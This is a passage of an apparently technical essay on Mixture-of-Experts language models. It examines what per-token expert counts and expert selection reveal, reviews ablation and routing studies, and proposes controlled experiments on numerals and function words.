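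The character after a comma or full stop is nearly always a space, which is easy to predict. If Graves is right, the extra steps at the comma or full stop help predict later characters rather than the next one. The same could happen in a language model, where later positions can use earlier results through attention. A high expert count could therefore reflect the token being read, the next token or a later one.

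The network predicted the digits of two long ID numbers badly, but it didn't take extra steps on them. Extra steps could not have helped, since the digits were essentially random. In a separate task, networks had to add numbers of up to five digits. The number of steps they took rose roughly in line with the number of digits, by about one step per digit in the most efficient networks. So in these tasks, digits got extra computation only where it could improve the answer.

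Graves's results are a useful precedent but not direct evidence about experts. The steps in his networks run one after another and reuse the same parameters, while experts in a layer run side by side. Training adjusted the number of steps directly by weighing prediction errors against the penalty, but it doesn't adjust the threshold in Expert Threshold routing this way. On Wikipedia text, his networks made about as many errors with extra steps as without them.

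### Which experts run

A count also doesn't show which experts were active. In a layer with 16 experts, the count can take 17 values, but there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible sets of experts. Two tokens with three active experts each may have none of them in common.

Even when a model uses the same number of experts for every token, its selection of experts carries information about the token. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, recorded which experts six such models selected for about 116,000 tokens of English. They then trained a small network to predict each token's part of speech from the list of experts alone. It was right for 75 to 89% of tokens, depending on the model. Total fanout could not have helped with this prediction, because it is the same for every token in these models. The small network may partly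 be recognising common words by their experts, since always guessing a word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time.

Chen and Yao tested how much the choice matters for prediction. They kept the count at 8 of 256 experts per layer and changed how the Qwen model selected or weighted them:

| Selection and weights | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on Python code |
|---|---|---|
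| Normal | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Normal selection, equal weights | 9.95 | 3.11 |
| Random draw that favours high router scores | 27.22 | 6.09 |
| Completely random selection | 117.39 | 18.69 |

All four versions use the same number of experts for every token, but on Wikipedia text the worst has about 18 times the perplexity of the best.

#### An expert for closing brackets

Herbst and colleagues tried to find out what individual experts do. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest at some token. A language model read these passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. A second language model used the description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on this test.

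The descriptions were usually narrower than a subject such as biology or programming. One expert in OLMoE's last layer is active inside LaTeX formatting commands and makes closing brackets more likely. A formula with a missing bracket may not display at all, so an expert can help the model predict a token that is necessary but has hardly any meaning of its own.

To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences in which an expert should run at one word and promote another, the target word. In "the elephant in the room", the expert should run at the second "the" and promote "room". They estimated how much each expert in the layer contributed directly to the target word's score. In most cases, the expected expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. Ranking first is better evidence than ranking in the top eight, which shows little more than that the expert ran, since OLMoE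 runs only eight experts per layer for each token.

The example is still useful because the expert that helps to produce "room" runs at "the", a function word, and would count towards the fanout of "the".

#### Experts that strongly affect the output

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the most influential experts, which they call driver experts. They changed an expert's router logit by a fixed amount and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They then listed words that the router tends to send to these experts. The models were Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and a Qwen model, which all use a fixed number of experts per token.

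They concluded that driver experts are more often associated with function words, and that experts specialising in a subject are more often associated with content words. If so, a low count would be a poor sign of low importance, because the few experts that function words get in most of the models with variable counts could be among the most influential.

Their examples only partly support this. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the words are "what", "how", "because" and "therefore". For GSM8K, they are "sum", "minimum", "average" and "maximum", which are content words, and two of them are also on the list for the subject experts. Position may explain some of the MMLU words. Hu and colleagues found that tokens near the start of a sentence are more likely to reach a driver expert, and questions often begin with "what" or "how".

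There is better evidence that the experts themselves affect the model's output. When Hu and colleagues reduced the router scores of driver experts in the Qwen model, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 81.2% to 75.0%. Reducing the scores of the subject experts lowered it only to 80.4%. All the tokens in this comparison had the same number of experts, so the count could not have revealed the difference between the two groups of experts.

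### Removing experts from numerals

A direct test would take the extra experts away from numerals and see which predictions get worse. This is easy to do in an ET model. Its gates don't have to sum to 1, so we can delete an expert's term from the sum and leave the others as they are. If the loss at position $s$ is $\ell_s$ normally and $\ell'_s$ after we remove experts at position $t$, the total effect is

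$$\Delta_t = \sum_{s \ge t} (\ell'_s - \ell_s).$$

The sum includes later positions because the changed hidden state can affect them through attention. Removing experts from "48" in the story might have little effect on the prediction of the next word, "of", but make "24", several lines later, much harder to predict.

The control is to remove the same number of experts from other words in the same layers. These words should match the numerals in frequency and position, as in the regression, and in their original expert counts and gate values. Otherwise we might compare a numeral that loses two of its three experts with a noun that loses its only two. If $\Delta_t$ is much larger for numerals than for the matched words, the numerals' extra experts are unusually useful. If $\Delta_t$ is close to zero for numerals, most of their extra experts are unnecessary.

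None of the published experiments singles out numerals in this way, but several show how the test should be designed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed individual neurons inside experts. Removing the 10% most important for code or mathematics brought scores in those subjects close to zero, while removing a random 10% never lowered scores by more than 16 points. Targeted removal did more damage than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons. The amount removed was the same, so the difference must come from which neurons were removed.

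A random control can also be too weak. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) blocked single experts in a small model with 1,024 very simple experts per layer. Blocking one associated with words about time reduced the probability of such words by 33.7%, and also blocking up to 99 similar experts made no further difference. Blocking a random expert had no effect. But the model runs at most 12 experts per layer at a time, so a random expert had only about a 1% chance of being in use. A fairer control would block another expert that was running for the same token.

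Their results for numbers suggest that an expert's label can be misleading. Blocking an expert associated with number words changed nothing, because the router rarely selected it for the test sentences. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found numbers spread over five groups of experts, including separate groups for small integers and for ordinals such as "third".

#### Keeping the weights right

In models whose gates sum to 1, a test that removes an expert also strengthens the remaining ones. Chen and Yao separated these two effects. The eight selected experts in their Qwen model have 18% of the router's total probability, and the model multiplies their weights by about 5.5 to make them sum to 1. With four experts, the multiplier is larger and the layer's output is stronger than it is with the usual eight.

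Halving the experts this way lowered the MMLU score by 4.65 points. Chen and Yao then kept the same four experts but divided their probabilities by the sum of the top 16 experts' probabilities, which made the output weaker. The loss shrank to 0.35 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the original loss came from the strength of the output rather than the missing experts.

The setting with the lowest perplexity scored 1.1 points below the best setting on MMLU, so a test on numerals should report both the loss and the number of problems solved. MMLU answers are single letters, so a model might keep its MMLU score without half its experts and still need them for a long calculation.

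#### Giving every token the same count

The opposite approach is to remove the variation and see whether the model gets worse. *ProbMoE* has the nearest results, for versions of OLMoE fine-tuned on GSM8K:

| Fine-tuning method | Experts per token in the test | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed at 8 | 8 | 45.9% |
| Ordinary, fixed at 8 | 4 to 8, average 5.04 | 38.6% |
| ProbMoE, 4 to 8 | 4 to 8, average 5.02 | 44.5% |
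| ProbMoE, fixed at 8 | 8 | 50.2% |

The ordinary model loses 7.3 points when its expert count starts to vary, while a model trained with a varying count does nearly as well as the ordinary one with all eight experts. So a model has to learn to work with a varying count, and imposing equal counts on a trained ET model could likewise hurt its performance because it wasn't trained with them. Training a second model with equal counts from the start would be a fairer test. Zhou and colleagues came close to this when they capped expert choice at two experts per token.

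The table can't show whether the right tokens got more experts. That would require another row for a ProbMoE model trained and tested with exactly five experts for every token. If that model also scored about 44.5%, the variation between tokens would have made no difference to the score.

We could also test this by shuffling the counts among the tokens in a passage. Each token would get the number of experts that the router had chosen for another token in the same layer, but would still use its own highest-scoring experts. This keeps the average and spread of the counts but breaks their link with content. A clear rise in loss would mean that the model benefits from its own allocation. We could then shuffle the counts only among numerals and function words to see how much of the benefit comes from giving those two groups different counts.

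Some tokens may need different experts more than they need additional ones. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choice with random alternatives that used the same number of experts. The router chose well when the model was confident. At uncertain steps in hard mathematical problems, however, other sets of the same size regularly gave better predictions, and the router's scores did not identify them. Retraining only the last layer's router changed how many competition problems two of the models solved. A high count at such a step would therefore not show that the extra experts were the right ones.

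Measuring accuracy on whole problems requires a model that can solve them, and Sun and colleagues' models are probably too small. LongCat-Flash is large enough, but it gives digits few experts in its first layer, so the test would have to add experts instead of removing them. We could fill each digit's empty slots with its next-best working experts, do the same for matched words as a control, and rescale the output to its usual strength. If the model solves no more problems than before, its digits already had enough experts.
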